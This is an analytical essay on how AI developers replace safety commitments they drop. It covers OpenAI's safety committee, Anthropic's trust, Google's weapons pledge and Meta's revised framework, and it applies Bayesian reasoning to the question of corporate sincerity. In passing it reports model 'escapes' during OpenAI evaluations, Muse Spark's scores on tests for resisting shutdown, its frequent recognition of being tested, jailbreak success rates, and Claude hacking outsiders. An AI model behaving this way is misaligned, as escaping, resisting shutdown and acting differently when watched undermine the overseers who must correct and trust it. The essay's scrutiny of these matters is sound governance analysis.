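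The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it included these decisions. The contract that gives the committee an approval right determines whether it could have ordered staff to stop the evaluations, but OpenAI hasn't published that contract. Afterwards, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is a sensible role, but much weaker protection than hearing about the first escape in time to prevent the second.

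Part-time directors can't fairly be expected to follow every test, so the committee needs its own staff who can. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring and tends to read OpenAI's silence unfavourably. But Taylor's description is consistent with its concern and suggests that the committee relies on information from the people it supervises.

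### Who sits above the committee

The nonprofit's board controls the committee and appoints the for-profit company's directors. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they were in effect supervising themselves. The nonprofit also owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Delaying a profitable model could therefore reduce the money the nonprofit can give away. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is supposed to address this conflict, but it is very hard to check what directors had in mind.

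The attorneys general required a little more separation, giving OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the nonprofit's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Ten months later, OpenAI still had only one such director. It had added two directors, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

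The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, announced that Paul Christiano would be the second director. He would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and would observe the company's board without a vote. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since tested advanced models for the US government. He is a strong choice because he has the expertise to question what staff tell the committee. His appointment also gives the committee a second member with no seat on the company's board. The announcement is undated, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI met the late-October deadline.

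### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company than OpenAI's committee is, but it has less direct control over releases. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Their power to elect most of the board is considerable, because they could eventually replace directors who ignored safety, but using it would be a slow and drastic way to object to a single model.

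Anthropic gave the trust more practical tools in RSP 3.2, on 29 April 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. The trust can request a review even if Anthropic concludes that none of its models is highly capable.

But a review does not by itself cause a delay. The trust's closest thing to a veto is a rule from February that requires both the trust and the board to approve continuing with a dangerous model if Anthropic's case for doing so rests heavily on the risk from competitors. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models as low or very low in both of its 2026 reports, so there is no public sign that this rule has applied yet.

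| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The nonprofit's board, mostly made up of company directors | The existing trustees |
| What it sees | Briefings on safety tests before major releases; the chair attends company board meetings | Regular briefings and full Risk Reports |
| Power over a release | Can halt it at any level of risk | Must approve it only if the case rests heavily on risks from competitors |
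| Known use | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 | None; no review requested by mid-August 2026 |
| Public reporting | None required on its decisions | No known account of how it has used its powers |

Anthropic discovered the eleven-month gap in its bioweapons filters in the same month that the trust received its new powers, which gave the trust an obvious occasion to use them. But the trust hadn't asked for a review by the time the company disclosed the gap in August.

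The trustees may have had good reasons not to ask for a review. They may have been satisfied with what Anthropic told them privately, or may have preferred to wait for the published report. But the safeguard failure was serious and in an area that METR's reviews didn't cover. The trust could have asked for a review without stopping any of Anthropic's work, and because it didn't, it is hard to know when it would use this power.

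The trust's new powers therefore replace very little of what Anthropic gave up in February, though the company never said they would. The trust can now ask for a written account of missing safeguards, whereas under the old policy their absence was supposed to stop a model.

### Google's outside council and its internal ones

Google's first attempt at an outside body was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an eight-person group it announced in March 2019 to advise it on the ethics of AI. Many employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met, and said it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

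Losing the council did little harm to safety, since Google chose the members and they could only have given advice. The promise that followed was even weaker, because it had no date and almost any conversation with an outsider would satisfy it. Google has since allowed outside organisations to test some of its models, which is arguably more useful than a council that meets a few times a year. But nothing connects those tests to the 2019 promise, so no one can verify whether Google kept it.

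Google DeepMind later became less specific about who inside the company approves its safety decisions. Its February 2025 framework named several councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The September version left the decision to an "appropriate governance function". Zhu counted 32 material changes to commitments in that revision and found that the company had clearly identified only eight.

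The change removed a way of checking who had made a decision. Under the older wording, a journalist or regulator could ask whether the AGI Safety Council had approved a particular model and who sat on it. Under the newer wording, the "function" could be a council of senior scientists or a single executive responsible for launching a product. The councils were internal bodies, so Google didn't remove an outside check. Nor does the change show that Google abolished them. They may still meet and make the same decisions, and a framework that names committees goes out of date whenever the company reorganises.

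## Did substitute safeguards follow when other rules were dropped?

OpenAI, Google and Meta have each loosened rules about particular dangers or uses of AI and named other safeguards instead. OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions largely after it had introduced the new protections, but for the risk of AI persuasion it relied on measures it already had. Google replaced its pledge on weapons with a safeguard that is hard to check. Meta softened two of its most important rules while adding dozens of commitments.

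### OpenAI and persuasion

Until April 2025, persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would rate a model "high" if its writing was about as persuasive as the best human work, and the framework did not allow the release of models rated high. OpenAI had rated several models, including GPT-4o, "medium".

The persuasion category had some practical effect. In February 2025, OpenAI said it would not offer developers the model behind deep research, its tool for writing long reports, while it worked on better ways to assess persuasion. It removed the category two months later, and in June it gave developers access to deep research models. OpenAI may have finished the work by then, but its framework no longer required that work.

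OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It had a reasonable case for the change. The new framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, while propaganda usually works slowly and its effect depends on who spreads it as well as how well it is written.

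But OpenAI already had all three substitutes. It had banned political campaigning before May 2024, when it published the first Model Spec and reported on covert influence operations it had disrupted. None of them would count as a replacement under the payment-card rule that a substitute must go beyond existing requirements.

OpenAI has continued its investigations, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence operations, scams and hacking groups. The investigations probably do more against current propaganda than a laboratory test would. However, investigators find misuse only after it has started, and only on OpenAI's own services, so they can't warn the company that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one before it is released.

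The 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't require a test for that. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which Zhu lists among OpenAI's safety documents, so such a requirement could also appear there.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and Anthropic introduced early risk tiers for it in a compliance document in March 2026. These additions weaken the argument that persuasion doesn't belong in a safety framework, but they don't show that anyone can measure it well.

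### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, defended the new principles in a blog post. They cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on goals including national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of appropriate human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

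Google's old pledge ruled out weapons but allowed other military work and some surveillance. An employee who learned that Google was building a weapon could point to a rule against it. Under the new principles, the employee would have to argue that the company's oversight was inappropriate or that the project's risks were too high.

Google adopted the new wording on the day it dropped the old, so there was no gap in its written principles. The new wording's requirements are much less clear, because Google doesn't specify in the principles who carries out the due diligence or what result would end a project.

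Google's later military work doesn't show whether the company accepted it after a demanding review or a cursory one. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it offered its staff Google's Gemini models on a new AI platform. A published review procedure or a documented refusal would be much better evidence. The substitute can't be verified from its wording and the contracts alone, and it is weaker than the pledge because it rules out no particular use.

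### ChatGPT's restrictions and age checks

OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious in 2025, after reports that it had reinforced some users' delusions and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. On 14 October, Sam Altman announced that the company would relax the restrictions in most cases. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He also said OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools.

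| Measure | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | Within a month of 2 September 2025 | Launched on 29 September |
| A version of ChatGPT with more personality | A few weeks after 14 October 2025 | GPT-5.1 launched on 12 November |
| Fuller age checks | December 2025 | OpenAI began a wide rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026 |
| Erotica for verified adults | December 2025 | Missed; OpenAI moved its target to early 2026 |

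OpenAI introduced the mental health safeguards before the warmer personality. It updated ChatGPT's default model in early October and published results on 27 October, about two weeks before it released GPT-5.1. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimated that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI graded these results itself, and even by its own figures a fifth to a third of the bad responses remained. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Altman's claim to have mitigated the problem was therefore partly right, but many people could still receive a bad answer.

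OpenAI had made its plan to allow erotica in December conditional on age checks. When the checks were late, it delayed erotica too, which is how a substitute safeguard ought to work.

The warmer personality is a less clear-cut case. It reached teenagers as well as adults about two months before the wider rollout of age prediction, and parental controls help only families that link their accounts. OpenAI did not break a promise, because Altman had tied the age checks to adult content. He also told critics that the company was not loosening its mental health policies and would treat users in crisis differently from other adults.

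### Meta's new rules for dangerous models

Meta changed many more commitments in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 revision of its safety framework. Zhu counts 57 new commitments and 13 strengthened ones, against 11 that Meta weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

The totals don't show how much each commitment matters, and two of the changes that loosened the framework altered what Meta does after it finds that a model is dangerous.

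| Subject | 2025 framework | April 2026 framework | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to high risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy once validated mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Mixed |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development if Meta can't mitigate the risk | Develop if the risk is within acceptable levels | Weaker |
| Main test for a dangerous model | Whether it would "uniquely enable" a threat | Whether it could "substantially contribute" to one | Stronger |
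| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Adds models that surpass Meta's own in a dangerous area, and those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Stronger |
| Loss of control | Not a tracked risk | A tracked risk | New |

The change at the high risk level is smaller than the labels suggest. The old rule also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta could presumably release a model once it had done so. The new rule makes this explicit and requires more proof. For chemical and biological risks, Meta now needs strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack. Zhu classes the change as a weakening but notes that it also strengthened the rule in some ways.

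The change at the critical level is more worrying. In the 2025 text, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached that level and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The new summary table allows development when catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere in the new document, Meta sets a clearer and stricter standard, requiring safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If the two standards conflict, staff under pressure to continue development will have a reason to prefer the vaguer one.

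The new rule is also circular. A model can be classed as critical because it poses a risk that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment, yet the required response is to deploy it only after mitigating that risk. This implies that Meta must hold back the model until it changes the plan or finds a new safeguard, but the framework no longer includes a plain instruction to stop.

In exchange, Meta flags models earlier. It calls a model the "essential controlling factor" in a threat if the model uniquely enables it, and a "material factor" if the model substantially contributes to it. A model could easily be a material factor without being essential if it saved a skilled group months of work on a biological weapon they could eventually have made without AI.

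By widening the framework's scope, Meta has also largely closed a loophole left by the March 2025 edit. After that edit, Meta could have released a dangerous model that was slightly behind its rivals' and argued that the framework didn't apply to it.

### How Meta explained the changes

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and promises stronger deployment decisions. This fairly describes the earlier trigger and wider scope. But the post doesn't mention that "Do not release" and "Stop" were removed, so readers had to find that in the framework's change log.

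Meta states both changes plainly in the change log but gives no reason for them, even though it promises in the same document to publish a justification with each update. The log is also incomplete, since by Zhu's count readers could clearly learn of only 27 of the 81 material changes from Meta's account.

Meta's best argument, which it makes about the framework as a whole, is probably that its approach considers benefits as well as risks. If a safeguard removes the danger, withholding the model only denies people something useful. That is sensible, but it makes the framework depend heavily on whether the safeguards work and whether Meta can tell.

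### Muse Spark, released a day later

Meta dated the new framework 7 April 2026 and announced a new model the next day in *Introducing Muse Spark*. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risks before safeguards were applied. The old rule might therefore have held back the first model released under the new one.

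The old rule might not have stopped the release, though the timing looks bad. Meta could have argued that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, or that the old framework didn't cover Muse Spark because the model was clearly behind its rivals in some areas. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking test, while Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93.0% of a slightly smaller set.

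Meta's main safeguards were refusals of dangerous requests, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. As an example of the standard for refusals, the framework requires the system to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons.

Muse Spark scored 98.0%. In Meta's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4%, GPT-5.4 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%, so two of the three rivals would have failed the requirement. This is good evidence that Meta delivered a serious safeguard on time and that the requirement was not trivial.

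The requirement is much weaker when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. The system then passes if it refuses or answers safely at least 40% of the time, so it could give unsafe answers to most of the questions. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier releases.

General resistance to attacks was one of Muse Spark's weak points at launch. Attackers who adapted their requests over several turns got it to violate Meta's content policy 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered many kinds of harmful content, so it doesn't show how often the biological safeguards would have failed. But it suggests that a determined person could get past them much more often than the 98.0% refusal rate implies.

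### A limit just above the model's score

Meta's new rules on loss of control raise a different doubt, because one example limit allows a model to score up to 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which looks for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. The limit applies once a model passes a checkpoint, such as reliably completing software tasks that take a professional two hours.

Muse Spark scored 47.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta published its limit a day before releasing Muse Spark, which scored just under it. That is reason to suspect that Meta chose the limit with the score in mind, though the documents don't establish this. Either way, a limit that allows a model to misbehave in half of the tests is very lenient.

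Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the next version a score of 1.1%, so the limit soon stopped constraining Meta. Meta could evidently do far better than its rule required, so it could now tighten the rule with little difficulty.

Resistance to attacks also improved. In the July version of the test, Muse Spark 1.1 violated the content policy in 0.5% of attacks, compared with 25.2% for the original Muse Spark. The original scored 44.6% in the April report, so figures from the two reports aren't directly comparable.

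Meta needed better safeguards by then because it could no longer rule out that the unprotected model had reached the high level for cybersecurity too. It was also offering the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta concluded that its safeguards brought the risk back down to moderate or lower.

All these conclusions depend on tests, and Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research found that it did so at the highest rate Apollo had seen in any model. Meta's follow-up found evidence that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. That is fairly reassuring about the April launch, but a rule that allows release after successful tests becomes less safe as models get better at recognising tests.

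### Meta's promised reports and procedures

Meta promised a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". The Muse Spark report is dated 28 April, 20 days after launch, although Meta described its findings on launch day. The Muse Spark 1.1 report is dated 9 July, the day of release. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several AI agents to reason for longer, and finds that this version stays within the same risk levels.

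Meta has therefore kept its central promise for these models. The reports are detailed and include unflattering results, such as the misalignment score and the successful attacks. But "timely" is undefined, so even a much longer delay would be hard to call a breach.

Several other promises also have no date. Meta said it would publish its own model spec, covering matters such as whether its models should accept being shut down, and then test the models against it. It was also developing a procedure for employees to report violations of the framework, anonymously if they wished, with protection from retaliation.

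Under the planned reporting procedure, employees' reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so an employee who thinks they made the wrong decision would be complaining partly to the people who made it.

### Do the additions cover what Meta gave up?

Meta's substitute safeguards cover some of what the dropped rule covered. The requirement to validate safeguards addresses the same chemical, biological and cyber risks as the "Do not release" rule, and the Muse Spark results suggest that it led to real protection. Meta also kept a narrow ban on releasing models that may pose a hacking risk. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and will not deploy it until harder tests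 are complete.

Most of the additions that Meta lists are forms of disclosure. The preparedness reports let outsiders criticise a decision, but they don't stop a release. Naming the responsible officials makes it clearer whom to blame. Meta also promises to give authorities a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, but only "as appropriate", and the public may never see it.

The rules on loss of control deal with a danger that the old framework didn't track. They are welcome, but they can't make up for weaker protection against biological weapons.

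Meta's new framework is probably stronger than the old one for the models the company has released so far, because it covers more of them and requires evidence that the safeguards work. It is weaker for a model that reaches the critical level, because the old framework required Meta to stop, while the new one lets Meta judge whether the risk is acceptable. None of the additions lets anyone outside the company overrule that judgement.

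### Safeguards on a model that anyone can download

Meta has shown that it will sometimes wait for tests. According to its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), when Meta released this later model in September, it held back the most powerful reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing. The delay affected one feature and Meta expected it to be short, but it fits the new rule.

A harder test came on 15 October, when Meta published the weights of a large model for coding and for tasks that AI agents carry out on their own. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says people can run it on a desktop computer. Two of the main safeguards on the original Muse Spark, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users over time, depended on Meta running the model itself, so Meta can't apply them when people run the new model on their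 own computers.

The refusals stay in the model, but anyone with the weights can try to train them away. Meta's framework requires testing against people who can retrain an open model, and lists moving from a closed to an open release as an example of when to update a preparedness report. If Muse Spark Open is as capable in biology as the original Muse Spark, Meta would need to show that the model's protections survive retraining. Meta can't recall the weights if it later finds that they don't.

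## What does delivery or failure reveal about the company's stated reasons?

Outsiders can compare the reason a company gave for dropping a safety commitment with what it did afterwards, though they can't see its actual motives. If Anthropic removed its pause commitment because it believed that regular reports and achievable goals would reduce risk more, it should be willing to spend money and staff time on them. If it only wanted to escape the old rule, it had what it wanted on the day the new policy took effect, and would have little reason to finish the replacement measures.

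A company is "sincere" in this sense if the people who made the decision made it for the stated reason. A sincere company can still be mistaken or care about money. The word also simplifies, because the people involved in a decision may have different reasons for it. For example, Karnofsky's explanation of version 3.0, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, differs in emphasis from the one Anthropic's leadership published, and he believes both are honest.

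Promising a replacement is weaker evidence about a company's stated reasons than the work that follows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. For most replacements, that harm would be fairly small. Under Anthropic's old policy, a missing safeguard could in principle have stopped the company from training new models. Karnofsky expects a missed Roadmap goal to lead to embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. A company could accept those risks without much conviction.

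*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, contrasts costly signals with guarantees that make the feared action difficult or impossible. A safety framework that the company can amend is not such a guarantee, so outsiders have to keep watching what the company does.

### Bayes' rule and an illustrative example

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In the odds form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), it looks like this when applied to a company's sincerity:

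odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company is sincere ÷ chance of it if the company is insincere)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is sincere. Suppose also that a sincere company delivers a replacement on time and with comparable force 60% of the time, and an insincere one 20% of the time. Delivery is then three times as likely from a sincere company, so the odds of sincerity rise from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. Failure is half as likely from a sincere company (40% against 80%), so the odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%.

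The table adds two variations, in which the law compels delivery and in which the replacement depends on difficult research.

| Situation | Sincere company delivers | Insincere company delivers | Belief in sincerity after delivery | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary promise | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Law would compel delivery anyway | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Difficult research | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

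When the law requires a company to deliver a measure, delivery is almost no evidence of its motive, but failure is as informative as it would be without the law. When the measure depends on difficult research, success is still good evidence that the company was sincere, but failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because even a sincere company usually fails.

People who disagree about a company's sincerity can still agree on how strong the evidence is, and so use the same likelihood ratio. After an ordinary delivery, someone who thought the company was 20% likely to be sincere should move to 43%, and someone who started at 80% should move to 92%.

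A company's record matters, so even odds will often be the wrong starting estimate. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that, among US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, those that had complied poorly in the past were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. AI companies aren't factories with government inspectors, but it still seems right to start below even odds for xAI, which exceeded its own dishonesty limit within a week of publishing it.

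People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent deliveries would raise the odds from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But Anthropic's two on-time Risk Reports came from the same company under the same policy, so the second should change people's estimates less than the first did.

### What each stated reason predicts

It helps to test each stated reason separately, because some conduct fits one better than another. Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy was that it pressured staff to conclude that models were safe. If he was right, removing the threat of a pause should have made Anthropic's assessments more candid. In August, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk even though it thought its arguments probably supported the lower rating. This is consistent with his explanation, but the higher rating didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, so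 the company had little to lose by being candid.

Anthropic's official reason was that one company can't solve a problem that depends on all of them. A company that believes this should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and in early 2026 GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning called for. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic has called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, but Mowshowitz thinks its draft bill would override so much state law that it isn't clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replies that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI transparency law, than the one that passed. That is decent evidence that Anthropic wanted regulation, but the company made that argument before it dropped the pause commitment, so it isn't evidence of follow-through.

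The timing of a change is also evidence about the company's reasons. Karnofsky expects a company that made a commitment only to look good to keep it until it clearly starts to hurt, then abandon it. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment before concluding that any model needed safeguards the company lacked, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. This somewhat supports the stated reasons, though he also thought the last possible moment to drop it might come fairly soon. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 looks worse by the same test, because it came about a week before the company released the first model that needed the standard.

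Amodei and Calvin have argued about Anthropic's motives more broadly by listing what the company has done. Amodei lists costly acts, including refusing to sell to companies based in China and contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list includes $500 billion of computing deals and a letter to Congress that attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders more to a misconfiguration than to misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

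These lists offer some evidence of the company's general character, but very little about why it removed one particular rule. Amodei and Calvin also chose their examples knowing how things had turned out. A promise with a date attached is a fairer test, because the company makes it before anyone knows the result.

### Cheap, planned and compulsory replacements

Delivery is weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would have delivered too. Anthropic's internal report on data retention, for example, probably took a modest amount of staff time and committed the company to nothing. A safeguard is more convincing when the company discloses the resources involved, as OpenAI did by estimating how much computing power its new monitoring used.

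A replacement can also be something the company was doing anyway. When Anthropic promised alignment assessments as part of its Constitution goal, it wrote that its practices were "already fairly similar". Completing such a goal mostly shows that the company continued its existing work. To learn more, outsiders would need to know when the work began and what the company added after dropping the old rule.

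Desai (2026) argues in *Decoupling in a Different Way* that organisations sometimes do the opposite, following a practice but avoiding a formal policy on it to lower outsiders' expectations and keep the freedom to change course later. Desai found that US law enforcement agencies that used community policing practices more often were more likely to have formal policies on them, but that this link was weaker where competing pressures called for flexibility. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which it has not written into the RSP, fit this pattern. The company may value their work and still want to be free to end it. It could remove much of the doubt about its intentions by adding the evaluators to the policy.

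Legal duties create a similar problem for the Risk Reports. GovAI notes that their contents seem broadly consistent with what California and the European Union already expect companies to report, so publishing them on time deserves less credit than it would if they were entirely voluntary. The parts that go beyond the legal minimum are the most informative, and comparing the reports line by line with the legal requirements would identify them.

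*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by Bénabou and Tirole, uses a mathematical model to explain why it is hard to infer people's motives from their good deeds. Observers see the deed but not the mixture of real concern, material incentives and desire for a good reputation behind it. Adding a reward or a penalty makes the deed less informative about motives, because more people would do it for the incentive alone. The model is about individuals, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

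### Goals the company sets and grades itself

Anthropic sets and grades its own goals under the Roadmap. An insincere company in that position could choose easy goals and grade itself generously, so meeting them would be weaker evidence that its stated reasons were sincere.

Predictions made in advance help somewhat. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would finish the data-retention report but less sure about automated red-teaming, so its success with the red-teaming is more impressive. But a company can understate its confidence to make success look harder, so an outside grader with access to the scoring would help more.

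### Failures with good explanations

Research can fail even when everyone involved tries hard. Before accepting this as the reason a company didn't deliver, outsiders should ask whether the company had identified the difficulty in advance, how many people and how much computing power it put into the work, and whether it published what went wrong.

This explanation doesn't fit the Constitution goal very well. In the part on alignment assessments, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the work that used interpretability and high confidence in the rest. By its own account, it delivered the interpretability work. It fell short on testing its alignment arguments. That testing doesn't obviously depend on interpretability, and Anthropic had already tried it on a small scale.

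Anthropic said it had put its broader security goal ahead of its simulation of extreme security. Such a change of priorities can be a good reason to miss a deadline, but an insincere company could easily use it as an excuse. Outsiders could more easily judge whether the reason was sincere if Anthropic published how many people it moved and what they finished. Whether Anthropic meets the broader goal's deadline of July 2027 will also provide some evidence. Anthropic has since added to that goal, so at least the goal hasn't become easier.

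### Work that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy makes both delivery and failure weaker evidence of a company's motives, because outsiders may mistake hidden work for failure or an empty claim for delivery. Bénabou and Tirole note that people widely consider anonymous donations the most admirable, though they typically make up less than 1% of the total. By analogy, the best evidence of a company's motives might be expensive safety work that it never advertised, but outsiders can't credit work they don't know about. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting when such work began and roughly what it cost.

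Silence about a removed commitment is also hard to interpret. Developers' accounts fail to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings, and Zhu considers two explanations. One is structural secrecy, in which specialists see only their own part of an organisation and nobody sees the whole. That would make the accounts incomplete, but it wouldn't explain why the omissions favour the company. Decoupling, in which what an organisation does differs from the formal structure it displays, fits the pattern better.

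Zhu doesn't infer intent, because the people who write change logs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. This caution seems right. A company's internal list of changes would be much stronger evidence of intent, because it would show whether staff knew about a weakening that they left out of the public account.

### Delivery after criticism

Companies sometimes keep their promises because outsiders are watching them. For example, OpenAI's safety committee kept its powers through a restructuring that two attorneys general reviewed, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without that review.

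Short and Toffel found that organisations were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Organisations were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short, interviewed by Ruvinsky in *Virtue or Else*, suggests that activists can also provide some of this scrutiny. A company under scrutiny is therefore more likely to deliver, but its delivery is weaker evidence of its motives.

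The dates of internal decisions would show whether the work began before the criticism. It would also help to see whether the company keeps the measure after public attention moves elsewhere. A safeguard adopted under pressure still protects people while it is in place, but the company's motive gives some indication of what it will do when the pressure stops.

### Can a sincere company offer a weak replacement?

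One objection to this inference is that a company can be honest about its reasons and still offer a much weaker replacement. GovAI, for example, largely accepts Anthropic's justification for version 3.0 but thinks the company could have made more unconditional commitments.

The objection is partly right. Karnofsky believes that rigid promises often push companies towards the wrong actions, so he would prefer a looser replacement. The 60% in the example is too high for a company that thinks this way. If such a company would deliver a replacement of comparable force only 25% of the time, against 20% for an insincere company, delivery would raise belief in its sincerity from 50% to 56%, and failure would lower it to 48%. The strength of the new wording would then be very weak evidence of motive.

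The quality of the work can still be evidence about the company's reasons. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in version 3.0 requires a Risk Report or a Roadmap to be good, and he wants outsiders to compare the actual documents. He wrote in February that Anthropic aimed to get regular outside reviews as soon as possible, although the policy required them only at an extreme level of capability. METR then reviewed parts of both reports. An insincere company would not have needed to allow this. Allowing it was also risky, because Anthropic would have had little recourse against unfair criticism.

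But a company can't use its dislike of rigid rules to explain every disappointing result. If weak wording, missed goals and thin reports are all compatible with its stated reason, its successes can't support that reason either. The company should say in advance what result would show that its more flexible approach had failed.

### Does delivery show that the removal was justified?

If a developer delivers its promised measures on time, that is good evidence that it sincerely believed in its plan, but very poor evidence that the plan worked. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on organisations, distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. An organisation with the second kind of gap does what its policy says, but the activity has little clear connection to its purpose. For example, a developer could publish every report it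 had promised without making its models any safer.

Even a useful replacement doesn't show that the company had to remove the old rule. Karnofsky's worry about giving staff two incompatible plans applies mainly to the Roadmap. He thinks the Risk Reports conflicted less with the old policy, though he expected that policy to distort them. Anthropic could therefore have published some version of the reports while keeping the pause commitment, so their publication does little to show that it had to drop the commitment.

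Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues that a company must answer for breaking a promise, and for making one it was bound to break, even if breaking it is the right decision. He adds that almost nobody thinks Anthropic should pause senselessly just because it once said it would.

To justify removing the old rule, Anthropic would need evidence about the rule itself. The most useful evidence would be a specific decision that the rule distorted, or a case where it would have required a pause that left the public less safe. The company may have such evidence internally, but publishing a Risk Report on time is not a substitute for it.

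## What rules can tie the removal of a safeguard to its replacement?

In nearly every case so far, the developer alone decided when to end the old commitment and when, if ever, to start its replacement. California and the European Union now regulate how developers revise their safety frameworks, but neither requires a replacement to be working before the old commitment ends. Regulators of medicines and wetlands have dealt with promised substitutes for decades, and their experience suggests some stronger rules and the drawbacks those rules would have.

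### What the law requires when a framework changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

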